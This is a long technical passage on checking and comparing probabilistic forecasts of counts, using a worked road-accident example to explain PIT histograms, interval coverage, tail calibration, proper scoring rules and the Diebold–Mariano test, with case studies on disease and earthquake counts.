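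Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and what happened. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, define a forecast as calibrated if nobody could tell the observed value from a random draw from the predictive distribution. Sharpness is how narrow that distribution is, and it depends only on the forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should make their distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated, an aim most forecasters now accept. A narrow distribution is useful only if it is calibrated. For example, a forecaster who gives exactly 2 accidents a probability of 100% every year has the sharpest possible forecast, but is wrong in 73% of years even if the true distribution is Poisson with a mean of 2.

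### A calibrated forecast can be useless

Suppose again that an authority has 1,000 junctions, half with a true mean of 1 accident a year and half with a true mean of 3, and that the count at each junction follows a Poisson distribution. One forecaster knows each junction's true mean, while another doesn't and gives every junction the average of the two distributions.

| Accidents in the year | Junctions with mean 1 | Junctions with mean 3 | Same forecast for all |
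|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 14.9% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 7.7% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 18.5% | 9.4% |

The shared forecast is calibrated. It implies that about 94 of the 1,000 junctions will have five or more accidents, and on average 94 will. But about 92 of those will be among the 500 dangerous junctions, and the shared forecast doesn't help the authority find them. The informed forecaster's distributions are sharper, with an average variance of 2, compared with 3 for the shared forecast.

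The shared forecast meets even a strict definition of calibration. Auto-calibration requires each forecast to match the outcomes in the cases that received it. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) calls this the strongest kind of calibration that considers only forecasts and outcomes. All 1,000 junctions received the same forecast, and their counts together follow it exactly.

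A stricter definition also requires the forecasts to match the outcomes among sites with the same recorded features. The shared forecast can fail that test. If the dangerous junctions have more traffic, about 5% of the busy junctions and about 37% of the quiet ones will have no accidents, although the forecast was 21% for both.

More information can make a calibrated forecast sharper. The negative binomial forecast for the invented junction has a variance of 4. If the authority updates the forecast for each such junction with one year of that junction's accident record, the average variance falls to 3. The variance rises at some junctions, including the one with five accidents, and falls at others. If the model is right, both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the updated set is more useful.

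### Placing a count within its distribution

The usual check of calibration is the probability integral transform, or PIT, which gives each outcome's position within its predictive distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. For a continuous quantity such as wind speed, the PIT is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes will fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on, so a histogram of the PIT values will be flat.

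Because accident counts are whole numbers, the histogram of the ordinary PIT can be jagged even when the forecast is perfect. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, the probability of 0 accidents is 0.135, of at most 1 is 0.406, of at most 2 is 0.677, and of at most 3 is 0.857. The PIT can take only these values and a few higher ones. It is never below 0.135, so the lowest tenth of the histogram stays empty. The tenth from 0.4 to 0.5 gets 27% of the outcomes, and the next one gets none.

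The remedy is to give each count the whole stretch of the scale that belongs to it. A count of 3 takes the stretch from 0.677, the probability of at most 2, to 0.857, the probability of at most 3. In the randomised version, a computer picks a point in that stretch at random:

PIT = F(k − 1) + V × [F(k) − F(k − 1)]

where k is the observed count, F(k) is the forecast probability of at most k accidents, F(−1) is 0, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are right, the values are uniform. The drawback is that two analysts with the same data will get slightly different histograms.

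Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a version without random numbers in 2009. It spreads each count evenly over its stretch instead of picking one point:

1. For each site, find F(k − 1) and F(k) for the count that occurred.
2. Share that one observation among the bars of the histogram, in proportion to how much of the stretch lies in each bar.
3. Add up the shares from all the sites and divide by the number of sites.

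The stretch for the count of 3 is 0.180 long. With ten bars, it is split at 0.7 and 0.8 into lengths of 0.023, 0.1 and 0.057. The observation therefore adds 13% of its weight to the seventh bar, 55% to the eighth and 32% to the ninth. The sites can have different forecasts because each count is placed within the distribution forecast for its own site.

Sometimes a forecaster publishes only a few quantiles, the values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. Low counts often equal one or more of these quantiles exactly. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* suggests splitting such a count between the neighbouring histogram bars. If the count equals one quantile, half goes to each of two bars, and if it equals two, a quarter, a half and a quarter go to three bars.

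### Reading the histogram

The table shows the histograms that three wrong forecasts of the invented junction would produce over a very large number of such junctions. A correct forecast would have 20% in every row.

| Part of the PIT scale | Too narrow: Poisson forecast, negative binomial counts | Too wide: negative binomial forecast, Poisson counts | Too low: Poisson forecast of 2, Poisson counts with mean 3 |
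|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 14% | 25% | 16% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14% | 29% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% | 16% | 42% |

When the predicted distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails, and the histogram is U-shaped. When they are too wide, too many outcomes fall near the middle, and the histogram has a hump there. If the forecasts are too low, the bars rise from left to right, and if they are too high, the bars fall. Comparing point predictions with counts would not show that the distributions are too narrow or too wide.

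Aptech's documentation for *pitHistogram* reverses the meanings of the two shapes, saying that a hump means intervals that are too narrow and a U means intervals that are too wide. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give the correct reading, as does *Bayesian model selection techniques as decision support for shaping a statistical analysis*, which uses these histograms for counts from a vertigo trial. An analyst who saw a hump and followed Aptech's page would widen distributions that were already too wide. The help page for the R function *pit_histogram_sample* has an error in its formula for the randomised PIT, which starts from F(k) instead of F(k − 1). With that formula, a count of 3 at the invented junction could have a PIT of 1.04, although a PIT cannot exceed 1.

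Czado and colleagues tested their histogram on 200 simulated counts from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and α = 0.5. They compared three forecasts with the correct mean: a Poisson distribution, the true distribution, and a negative binomial distribution with α = 1, which is too wide. The formulas give the expected shapes of the histograms. With the Poisson forecast, about 29% of the counts fall in the lowest tenth, 20% in the highest, and only about 5% in each of the middle tenths. With the α = 1 forecast, 5% fall in the lowest tenth, 7% in the highest, and about 13% in each tenth between 0.5 and 0.8. Paul and Meyer's documentation of the R function *pit* includes code that repeats the experiment.

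With 200 counts, each bar for a correct forecast should hold about 20, and chance would typically move it by up to 4. The Poisson forecast has about 57 in its lowest bar, far too many to attribute to chance. The forecast that is too wide has about 10 in its lowest bar, which is suspicious, and its other bars are closer to 20. *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform* (2013) points out that detecting small departures from a flat histogram takes larger samples.

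A flat histogram is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated forecasts of something like the weather, where each day's conditions set a mean and the outcome varied around it. The ideal forecaster knew each day's mean. A "climatological" forecaster gave the same long-run distribution every day, like the shared forecast for the 1,000 junctions. An "unfocused" forecaster mixed the right distribution with a copy of it shifted up or down at random. The fourth forecaster used a forecast from one of three students, chosen at random each day. One student was always too high, one always too low and one always too uncertain. Every student's forecast was wrong, but their errors balanced, and the histograms for all four forecasters were essentially flat.

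Other checks can fail in the same way. Resin and colleagues constructed six equally common forecasts of an outcome with three possible values. Each forecast is wrong, but together they have a flat PIT and the right overall frequency of each value, and they pass several stricter checks. One gives probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% when the true ones are 60%, 30% and 10%. Auto-calibration would rule these forecasts out, but it is very hard to check for counts because a model rarely gives exactly the same distribution to enough sites. Resin and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks that look for different faults.

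### Counting the zeros, ones and twos

A simpler check compares how many sites had no accidents, one accident, two accidents and so on with the numbers the model predicts. The predicted number of sites without accidents is the sum of every site's probability of having none. The table of London's daily homicides was a check of this kind, using the same distribution for every day. Statisticians call agreement between the observed and predicted numbers marginal calibration.

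If the authority forecasts a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 for 1,000 junctions, it should expect about 135 junctions with no accidents, give or take 11, and about 271 with exactly two. If the counts actually follow a negative binomial distribution, it will find about 250 with none and 188 with two. Comparing the expected and observed numbers shows which counts the model gets wrong. Wilson and Einbeck (2021), in *A Graphical Tool for Assessing the Suitability of a Count Regression Model*, developed a plot with a plausible range for each of these numbers. Seeing which numbers fall outside their ranges can help the analyst find a better model.

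The guide *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* compares this check with the PIT. Numbers of sites are easier to understand than positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and they work especially well for counts near zero. But the predicted numbers combine a different distribution for each site, while PIT values are always compared with the same flat distribution.

### Why correct intervals cover too much

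Analysts also check prediction intervals by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A correct 50% interval should contain half of the outcomes for continuous quantities and will usually contain more than half for counts.

At the invented junction with Poisson counts, the middle 50% interval runs from 1 to 3 accidents and has a probability of 72%. Because counts are whole numbers, the interval can only be narrowed by dropping 1 or 3, which would reduce its probability to about 54% or less. The 80% interval runs from 0 to 4 and contains 95%. The 90% and 95% intervals both run from 0 to 5 and contain 98%. An analyst who saw 72% coverage for a 50% interval might conclude that the distributions were too wide, although they are exactly right.

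A fair test compares coverage with the probability that the model gives to the whole numbers in its interval. At the invented junction, coverage of 72% would support the Poisson forecast, while 50% would be strong evidence against it.

### Formal tests

Reading a histogram takes some judgement, so statisticians have also developed significance tests of calibration. One approach compares the actual errors with the size of error that the predictive distribution implies. For each junction, the analyst divides the squared error by the forecast variance. If the Poisson forecast with a mean of 2 is right, this ratio averages 1 over many junctions, and the average over 100 junctions has a standard deviation of 0.16. If the counts are negative binomial with α = 0.5, the average will be near 2, about six standard deviations too high. The same method works with other penalties, including the scoring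 rules in the next section.

Another approach looks for errors that depend on the forecast. For each site, the forecaster gives a level that the count has a 10% chance of exceeding. Counts should exceed this level equally often at sites with high and low forecasts, after allowing for the fact that counts are whole numbers. A model that exaggerates the differences between sites will fail this test, because counts will exceed the level too often where the forecast is low and too rarely where it is high.

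Analysts can also test whether PIT values are uniform. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that one such test, the Anderson–Darling test, is too strict in practice. It penalises even slight miscalibration so heavily that models become very hard to compare. No accident model is exactly right, so with enough data any of them will fail the test. The test also assumes the forecast errors are independent, which is unlikely for forecasts made on the same date. Its P-value does not measure how large the miscalibration is, which is what an authority usually needs to know.

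### Checking the worst years separately

A model can pass all the overall checks and still be badly wrong about very high counts, because such counts are too rare to affect the results much. Suppose the true distribution for the invented junction is the negative binomial, with a 3.5% chance of seven or more accidents. A forecaster halves that chance and splits the other half equally between counts of five and six. The top tenth of the PIT histogram would then contain 10.1% of the outcomes, instead of the 10% expected from a perfect forecast. That difference would be too small to notice, but the authority would be planning for half as many years with seven or more accidents as it should.

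Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, set two conditions for calibration in the tail. Outcomes must exceed a chosen threshold as often as forecast, and those that exceed it must be distributed as forecast. If the threshold is four accidents, the first condition concerns how often junctions have five or more in a year, and the second concerns how many accidents they have in those years. Among years with at least five accidents, the Poisson forecast implies that 9% will have seven or more, and the negative binomial implies 32%. The forecaster who halved the chance of seven or more would meet the first condition but not the second.

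Wessel and colleagues applied these conditions to forecasts of wind speed in the United Kingdom. They tested simple statistical models, neural networks that output distributions, and generative models. None of the three was calibrated for extreme winds, and making the model more flexible did not fix this. Adding a penalty for errors in the tail during training improved the forecasts of extremes but made the forecasts of ordinary winds worse. The same trade-off could arise in an accident model that has to forecast both quiet and very bad years, but wind speeds are continuous and accidents are counts, so the effect cannot be assumed to be the same size.

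### Good forecasts for each area, bad ones for the total

*Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) tests count forecasts unusually thoroughly, using weekly reports of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures from 1999 to 2024. Many of the counts are as low as those at road junctions. Amebiasis, a parasitic infection, averaged 0.34 cases per prefecture per week in the test period, and 78% of those counts were zero.

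The model gives each count a negative binomial distribution. A neural network sets the distribution's mean and overdispersion from the season and from recent cases in the prefecture, its nearest neighbours and the whole country. Huang refitted the model once a year, using only counts from before the forecasts, and tested forecasts of one to four weeks ahead on 677 weeks from 2012 to 2024. The counts were final figures, but anyone forecasting at the time would have had provisional ones. The model's forecasts scored 0.6% to 1.0% better than a rival neural network's, but the difference was distinguishable from chance for only one of the four diseases.

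The one-week-ahead forecasts for single prefectures were well calibrated. The distribution of the randomised PIT for syphilis was never more than 0.011 from uniform. The model gave zero cases an average probability of 45.6%, and 45.1% of the counts were zero. Its 50% intervals contained 78% of the syphilis counts, which is well above half but close to the 79% expected under the model.

Huang then added up the forecasts to get a distribution for each week's national total. The table shows the results for 95% intervals one week ahead.

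| Disease | Single prefectures: coverage the model implies | Single prefectures: actual coverage | National total: actual coverage | National total: after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 98.5% | 98.1% | 83% | 92% |
| *E. coli* infection | 98.3% | 98.4% | 86% | 96% |
| Legionellosis | 98.8% | 98.2% | 81% | 93% |
| Amebiasis | 99.1% | 99.0% | 92% | 95% |

The national intervals should have missed about one week in 20. For legionellosis they missed almost one in five.

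Public holidays were part of the reason. Fewer cases are reported everywhere at once around New Year, Golden Week in spring and the Obon festival in August, and the model had no information about these dates. For syphilis, the national interval contained the reported case count in only 41% of the 63 holiday weeks, compared with 87% of the other weeks. But holidays made no such difference for legionellosis, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

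The other cause was that the prefectures' errors were slightly correlated. When one prefecture had more cases than its forecast, the others tended to as well. The average correlation between two prefectures was tiny, between 0.01 and 0.03, but the model assumed it was zero once the recent past was taken into account. If n areas have errors of equal variance and any two have a correlation of ρ, then

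variance of the total = n × variance of one area × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The second term in the brackets comes from the pairs of prefectures. The 47 prefectures form 1,081 pairs, so even a small contribution from each adds up. For syphilis, the correlation of 0.024 multiplies the variance by 1 + 46 × 0.024, or about 2.1. A nominal 95% interval calculated without accounting for a doubling of the variance will contain only about 83% of the totals.

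The formula is only approximate here, because large prefectures vary more than small ones. It gives a factor of 2.3 for legionellosis, but the variance of the national errors outside holiday weeks was 3.2 times what the model implied.

None of this could show up in the checks on single prefectures, because correlation changes how the errors combine but not each prefecture's own distribution. To correct the national intervals, Huang measured how far earlier national forecasts had missed and widened later intervals accordingly. The corrected intervals were 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide and contained the actual national figure in 92% to 96% of weeks. Huang advises against using the uncorrected intervals.

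The results for single prefectures pool all 47 prefectures and all the weeks, so, as Huang acknowledges, they don't prove that the forecasts were calibrated in each prefecture at each time. Intervals could be too wide in some prefectures and too narrow in others.

A road network has far more sites than Japan has prefectures, so it is more sensitive to shared errors. For 1,000 junctions like the invented one, a correlation of only 0.001 between junctions doubles the variance of the total. The coefficient and traffic errors in the previous section raised the standard deviation of the total from 63 to 258, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.015. A severe winter or a change in how the police record accidents would increase the correlation further.

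A forecaster who simulates the total should therefore draw one set of coefficients and one error in regional traffic in each repetition, and use them for all the junctions. Drawing them separately for each junction would give a standard deviation of about 64, because the errors would cancel. The forecaster should also check the totals themselves, but yearly totals accumulate slowly. Even if 95% intervals contained only 83% of the totals, the forecaster would have a 47% chance of seeing at most one miss in ten years. Huang could find the problem because weekly data supplied 677 totals, so a road authority would do better to test weekly or monthly totals than yearly ones.

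### How much data a rare event needs

Suppose a model gives every junction a 1% chance of a fatal accident each year. If the model is exactly right, about 10 of 1,000 junctions should have one in a given year, give or take 3, and any number from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable. The observed frequency could therefore easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

A smaller sample may contain no events. If the true chance is 1% per site per year, there is a 37% chance of seeing no events in 100 site-years and a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. An authority with 100 junctions and one year without an event has almost no evidence about whether 1% is too high.

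As with other Poisson counts, the typical relative error in the frequency is about one over the square root of the number of events.

| Site-years at 1% a year | Expected events | Typical error in the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3% |

Distinguishing a mean of 2 accidents a year from a mean of 3 took about 25 site-years, or about 50 accidents. Distinguishing a 1% chance from a 1.5% chance takes about as many events, but collecting them takes about 5,000 site-years. Larger errors take less data to find. One year at 1,000 junctions is enough to choose between the Poisson and negative binomial models of the invented junction, because about 5 junctions would have seven or more accidents under the Poisson model and about 35 would under the negative binomial.

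No single junction will have 5,000 years of data, so the analyst has to pool many sites, and the check then covers only their average. If half of the junctions have a true annual chance of 0.2% and half have 1.8%, a forecast of 1% for all of them will pass. If the halves are tested separately, with 500 site-years each, the forecast predicts only five events in each half. The safer half would have about one and the more dangerous half about nine. Even if 1% were right for both, a given half would have one event or fewer 4% of the time by chance, and nine or more 7% of the time.

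The margin of three events also assumes that the sites are independent. If a severe winter raises the risk at every junction by half, 1,000 junctions will have about 15 events that year instead of the predicted ten. Another 1,000 junctions from the same winter would only make it seem more certain that the model is wrong, so the analyst needs data from several years as well as from many sites.

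## How do proper scoring rules decide between two count forecasts?

Calibration checks can expose a bad forecast, but they cannot rank two forecasts that both pass. The forecaster who gave all 1,000 junctions the same probabilities was as well calibrated as the one who knew each junction's true mean. A scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together. It assigns a penalty based on the predictive distribution and the count that occurred, and the model with the lower average penalty is better by that rule. Some sources, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), use rewards instead of penalties, so it helps to check whether higher or lower is better before comparing published scores.

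### When is a scoring rule proper?

Suppose the counts at a junction follow a distribution Q, and a forecaster reports a distribution P. Write S(P, k) for the penalty if k accidents happen. The rule is proper if, whatever P and Q are,

Σ Q(k) × S(Q, k) ≤ Σ Q(k) × S(P, k)

where each sum runs over all possible counts. The left side is the expected penalty for reporting the truth, and the right side is the expected penalty for reporting P. A forecaster who believes Q therefore cannot expect to gain by reporting anything else. If the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same distribution, the rule is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language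 Lisp, first stated the condition clearly in 1956.

The log score is the simplest strictly proper rule. Its penalty is −ln P(y), where y is the count that occurred. To prove that it is proper, subtract the expected penalty for reporting Q from the expected penalty for reporting P:

difference = −Σ Q(k) × ln[P(k)/Q(k)]

The logarithm of any number x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. Replacing ln[P(k)/Q(k)] with P(k)/Q(k) − 1 therefore gives

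difference ≥ Σ Q(k) − Σ P(k)

These sums cover the counts that are possible under Q, so the first sum is 1 and the second is at most 1. The difference cannot be negative, and it is zero only if P(k) = Q(k) for every count. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Lindgren (2026) uses in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* to show that the log score is strictly proper.

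The log score also distinguishes between the two calibrated forecasters. The expected average score is 1.62 for the one who knew every junction's true mean and 1.83 for the one who gave every junction the same probabilities.

### Two rules that reward false confidence

The linear score is the probability that a forecast gave to the count that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper. At a quiet junction where yearly accident counts are Poisson with a mean of 0.5, a year without accidents has a probability of 0.61. A forecaster who claims that zero is certain scores 1 in those years and 0 in the others, an average of 0.61. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities scores 0.61 in a year with no accidents, 0.30 in a year with one and 0.08 in a year with two, which averages only 0.47. Forecasters therefore get the best average linear score by putting all their probability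 on the most likely count. Under the log score, a forecaster who claimed that zero was certain would receive an infinite penalty in any year with an accident.

Lindgren gives another example, an early attempt to improve squared error by adding the forecast's own variance to it. The resulting score rewards forecasters for understating uncertainty, although penalising both error and uncertainty looks sensible. Suppose the invented junction's counts follow the negative binomial distribution, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. The Poisson forecast, which has half the true variance, has an expected penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. A forecast that exactly 2 accidents are certain has an expected penalty of 4, the best score available.

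### Four proper rules

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the count that occurred. A forecast that gave that count 25% receives a penalty of 1.39, and one that gave it 1% receives 4.61. The difference between two models' log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so adding these differences over many junctions is the same as multiplying the ratios. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the coefficients with the lowest total log score on the past data.

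The ranked probability score uses the whole distribution. If F(k) is the forecast probability of at most k accidents, the penalty is

Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]²

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the observed count is at most k and 0 otherwise. The score gives credit for near misses. Suppose seven accidents happen, and two forecasters had both given seven a probability of 10%. One put the remaining 90% on six accidents and the other put it on zero. Their log scores are the same, 2.30, but their ranked probability scores are 0.81 and 5.67.

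The ranked probability score of a single whole-number forecast equals its absolute error, so the score puts point predictions and full distributions on the same scale, in units of accidents. At the quiet junctions, predicting zero everywhere had a lower absolute error than predicting the correct mean of 0.5. But reporting the whole Poisson distribution with that mean beats the all-zero forecast, with an expected ranked probability score of 0.34 against 0.50.

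The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the forecast's mean μ and variance σ²:

(y − μ)² / σ² + ln σ²

The first term penalises misses that are large for the stated variance, and the second stops the forecaster from avoiding that penalty by stating a huge variance. This score corrects the fault in the rule that added the variance. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two distributions with the same mean and variance.

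The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no event, such as five or more accidents in a year. If p is the forecast probability of the event, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. The ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for "no accidents", "at most one", "at most two" and so on. A single Brier score is strictly proper for its own event but not for the full distribution of counts, as R-universe's *prediction scores* points out. For example, the forecaster in the previous section who moved half the probability of seven or more accidents to five and six would get the same Brier score for "five or more" as before.

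### Scoring the invented junction

The table gives the penalties for the junction's Poisson and negative binomial forecasts, which both have a mean of 2.

| Accidents in the year | Log score, Poisson | Log score, negative binomial | Ranked probability score, Poisson | Ranked probability score, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
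| 2 | 1.31 | 1.67 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 2.08 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.55 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 3.06 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 7 | 5.67 | 4.16 | 4.23 | 4.05 |

Under both rules, the Poisson forecast has the lower penalty in a year with 2 accidents, and the negative binomial has the lower penalty in a year with 7. The rules rank the forecasts differently in a year with 1 accident. The Poisson has a slightly better log score because it gave that count slightly more probability. The negative binomial has the better ranked probability score because it gave more probability to zero, and this score gives partial credit for probability on counts close to the actual one.

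One year's score, like one year's count, is weak evidence about a model, and the wrong model can score better in most years. If the negative binomial forecast is correct, 64% of junctions have between one and four accidents in a year, and the Poisson forecast has the better log score at all of them. Its margin is usually small when it wins but often much larger when it loses. Propriety concerns expected penalties, so only the average score can identify the better forecast.

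The next table gives those expected penalties when the negative binomial is correct. The last column divides the difference between the two forecasts' penalties by its standard error for 1,000 junctions observed for one year, assuming the junctions are independent.

| Rule | Poisson forecast | Negative binomial forecast | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
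| Log score | 2.01 | 1.88 | 6.1 |
| Ranked probability score | 1.07 | 1.04 | 5.9 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 2.69 | 2.39 | 4.2 |
| Brier score, five or more accidents | 0.101 | 0.097 | 2.9 |

Squared error is also a proper rule, but it cannot distinguish between forecasts with the same mean. The other four rules all give the correct forecast a better score. The log score separates the forecasts most clearly, though the ranked probability score is almost as good here. The Brier score uses only whether each junction had at least five accidents.

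Rare high counts affect the comparison much more under the log score than under the ranked probability score. The log score's penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability of the observed count approaches zero. In a year with 12 accidents, the Poisson forecast's log score is 6.5 worse than the negative binomial's. The two forecasts' ranked probability scores never differ by more than 0.27, however many accidents happen, because at higher counts each extra accident adds almost the same penalty to both. The 3.5% of junctions with seven or more accidents account for more than two thirds of the negative binomial's average advantage on the log score, but only about a quarter of its advantage on the ranked probability score.

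### Is the difference larger than chance?

A lower average score on one set of counts could still be luck. To test this, the analyst should subtract one model's penalty from the other's for each count and analyze the differences. A surprising count tends to raise both penalties, so the subtraction removes much of that shared variation. For the two forecasts and 1,000 junctions above, the standard error of the difference in average log score is 0.022, compared with 0.050 if the two averages are treated as unrelated.

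The counts must also be new to both models. Lindgren fitted several models to 20 simulated observations and compared their scores with that of the true model, which had generated the data. On those 20 observations, the most flexible model had a better (lower) average Dawid–Sebastiani score than the true model, 0.94 against 1.00. On 2,000 new observations, it scored 1.51 and the true model scored 1.08.

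A simple standard error treats every junction in every week as independent evidence. But a snowy week can make the same model score badly at hundreds of junctions at once, and the snow may last into the following week. The correlation of 0.001 that doubled the variance of the accident total would also double the variance of the average score difference, so a difference that appeared to be 2.0 standard errors from zero would be only 1.4.

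The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists developed for comparing forecasts, can deal with both kinds of dependence. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, applied it to maps of grid cells. For road junctions and weekly forecasts, it works as follows:

1. For each week, subtract one model's penalty from the other's at every junction, and add up the differences over all the junctions.
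2. Calculate the average of these weekly totals, d, over the T weeks.
3. Estimate the variance that allows for links between weeks, σ² = γ(0) + 2 × [γ(1) + … + γ(L)]. Here γ(0) is the variance of the weekly totals, γ(1) is the covariance between totals one week apart, and so on up to a gap of L weeks, beyond which the analyst treats them as unrelated.
4. Calculate z = √T × d / σ. If the two models are equally good, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual.

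If the analyst first adds the score differences over all junctions, they don't need to know how the junctions are correlated, because the weekly totals already include the effect. But this shrinks the sample. A year of weekly forecasts for 1,000 junctions gives 52,000 score differences but only 52 totals. Brehmer and colleagues say the normal approximation typically needs a number of periods in the low thousands, far more than the ten or so yearly totals a road authority might have.

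Their own data came from 5,514 daily forecasts of how many earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more would occur in each of 8,993 cells in Italy over the next seven days. Consecutive forecast periods overlapped by six days, so the researchers set L to 6. They compared the models' expected counts using a penalty equivalent to the Poisson deviance. The best model, a weighted combination of three others, scored 2.69, and one of its components scored 2.71. The difference gave z = 1.17, too small to rule out chance even with 15 years of data. Another component scored 2.80, and its difference from the combination gave z = 2.27.

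Earthquake researchers had been using a different test, which estimated the variance incorrectly because it left out cells and periods without earthquakes and treated the rest as independent. To check the Diebold–Mariano test, Brehmer and colleagues built two equally good artificial models and compared them 400 times. The P-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for equally good models, whereas the older test failed the same check.

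### Earthquakes and the single cell-week

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on a few rare counts. The paper re-examines its first version's finding that a neural network was better than a linear model at forecasting earthquakes in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. It divides the region into 17 cells and counts the earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in each cell every week. The models were trained on the first 80% of the weeks from 2010 to 2023 and tested on the last 144. Only six of the 2,448 cell-weeks in the test period had three or more earthquakes.

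The standard model in seismology, called ETAS, assumes that each earthquake raises the expected number of later ones. With Poisson counts, it predicted 124 earthquakes over the test period, and 121 happened. But it predicted only 0.72 cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes, and there were six, 8.3 times as many. If its probabilities were right and the cell-weeks independent, the chance of a discrepancy at least this large would be 0.00009. Alim then kept the same expected counts but made the forecasts negative binomial by adding one parameter for overdispersion. The expected number of cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes rose to 4.45, which is consistent with six, and the average log score improved from 0.181 to 0.171.

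The six busy cell-weeks fell in only five different weeks, so they were not fully independent evidence. To allow for this, Alim resampled blocks of five consecutive weeks 100,000 times, keeping all 17 cells together. The resulting 95% range for the number of busy cell-weeks was 2.0 to 11.9, still well above 0.72. The factor of 8.3 is less certain than the direction of the error, since it fell to 2.8 when Alim included earthquakes down to magnitude 3, many of which are missing from the records.

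The network's advantage over the linear model was less robust. Alim first compared their expected counts by Poisson deviance over five test years and found the network 6.6% better. But only the network could represent lasting differences between cells. When Alim gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell, the network's lead shrank to 3.4%, and the network was better in only two of the five years. The P-value was 0.57.

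Even that lead came from one cell-week out of 4,420. One cell had no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's expected count there fell to one billionth, the lowest value the software allowed. Two earthquakes then happened there in a single week in April 2020. The linear model's penalty for that week was 81.7, compared with an average of about 0.4 across the year's other cell-weeks. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model. The penalty was deserved in one sense, since the linear model had treated the event as practically impossible. But it reflected a fault in how that model handled an empty cell, and it is weak evidence about which model forecasts better elsewhere. Estimating the cell's constant partly from other cells' data would probably have avoided the problem.

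Alim also compared the log scores of the network and the version of ETAS with the extra parameter. ETAS scored better by 0.0032 on average, with a P-value of 0.043. A test period of that length would detect a true difference of 0.0045 four times out of five, but a difference of 0.0032 only about half the time. Alim concluded that there was not enough data to determine which model was better.

After fixing the code and the models, Alim downloaded new records for January 2024 to September 2026 and tested the forecasts again. The table shows the expected number of cell-weeks with at least three earthquakes in each period.

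| Forecast | First test, six occurred | New data, seven occurred |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS, Poisson | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| ETAS, one dispersion parameter | 4.45 | 4.16 |
| Neural network, negative binomial | 2.0 to 8.6 | 5.84 |
| Linear model, negative binomial | 4.84 | 15.2 |

The Poisson forecast failed again, and the extra parameter again corrected most of the error. The range for the network in the first test comes from training it five times with different random numbers. The linear model without separate constants failed for a different reason this time, because a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024 led to 45 recorded earthquakes in one cell-week, about twice the highest count in the training data. The model's exponential formula turned this unfamiliar input into a forecast of up to 9,957 earthquakes for a single cell-week, and a negative binomial distribution cannot correct an expected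 count that is so far off.

The same sequence of earthquakes reversed the closer comparison. The network's average deviance was 0.57, compared with 1.10 for the linear model with separate constants. From May 2024 onwards, when activity was back in the usual range, the network scored 0.311 and the linear models 0.315 to 0.323. So the network handled extreme inputs much better but had almost no advantage in ordinary weeks.

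### Averages, ranks and wins

Retailers who compare models on thousands of products can rescale each product's score, as they do with absolute error, and average the results to get the mean scaled score. They can also rank the models for each product and average the ranks, so they don't have to choose a scale. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, tested whether the two methods lead to the same choice of model.

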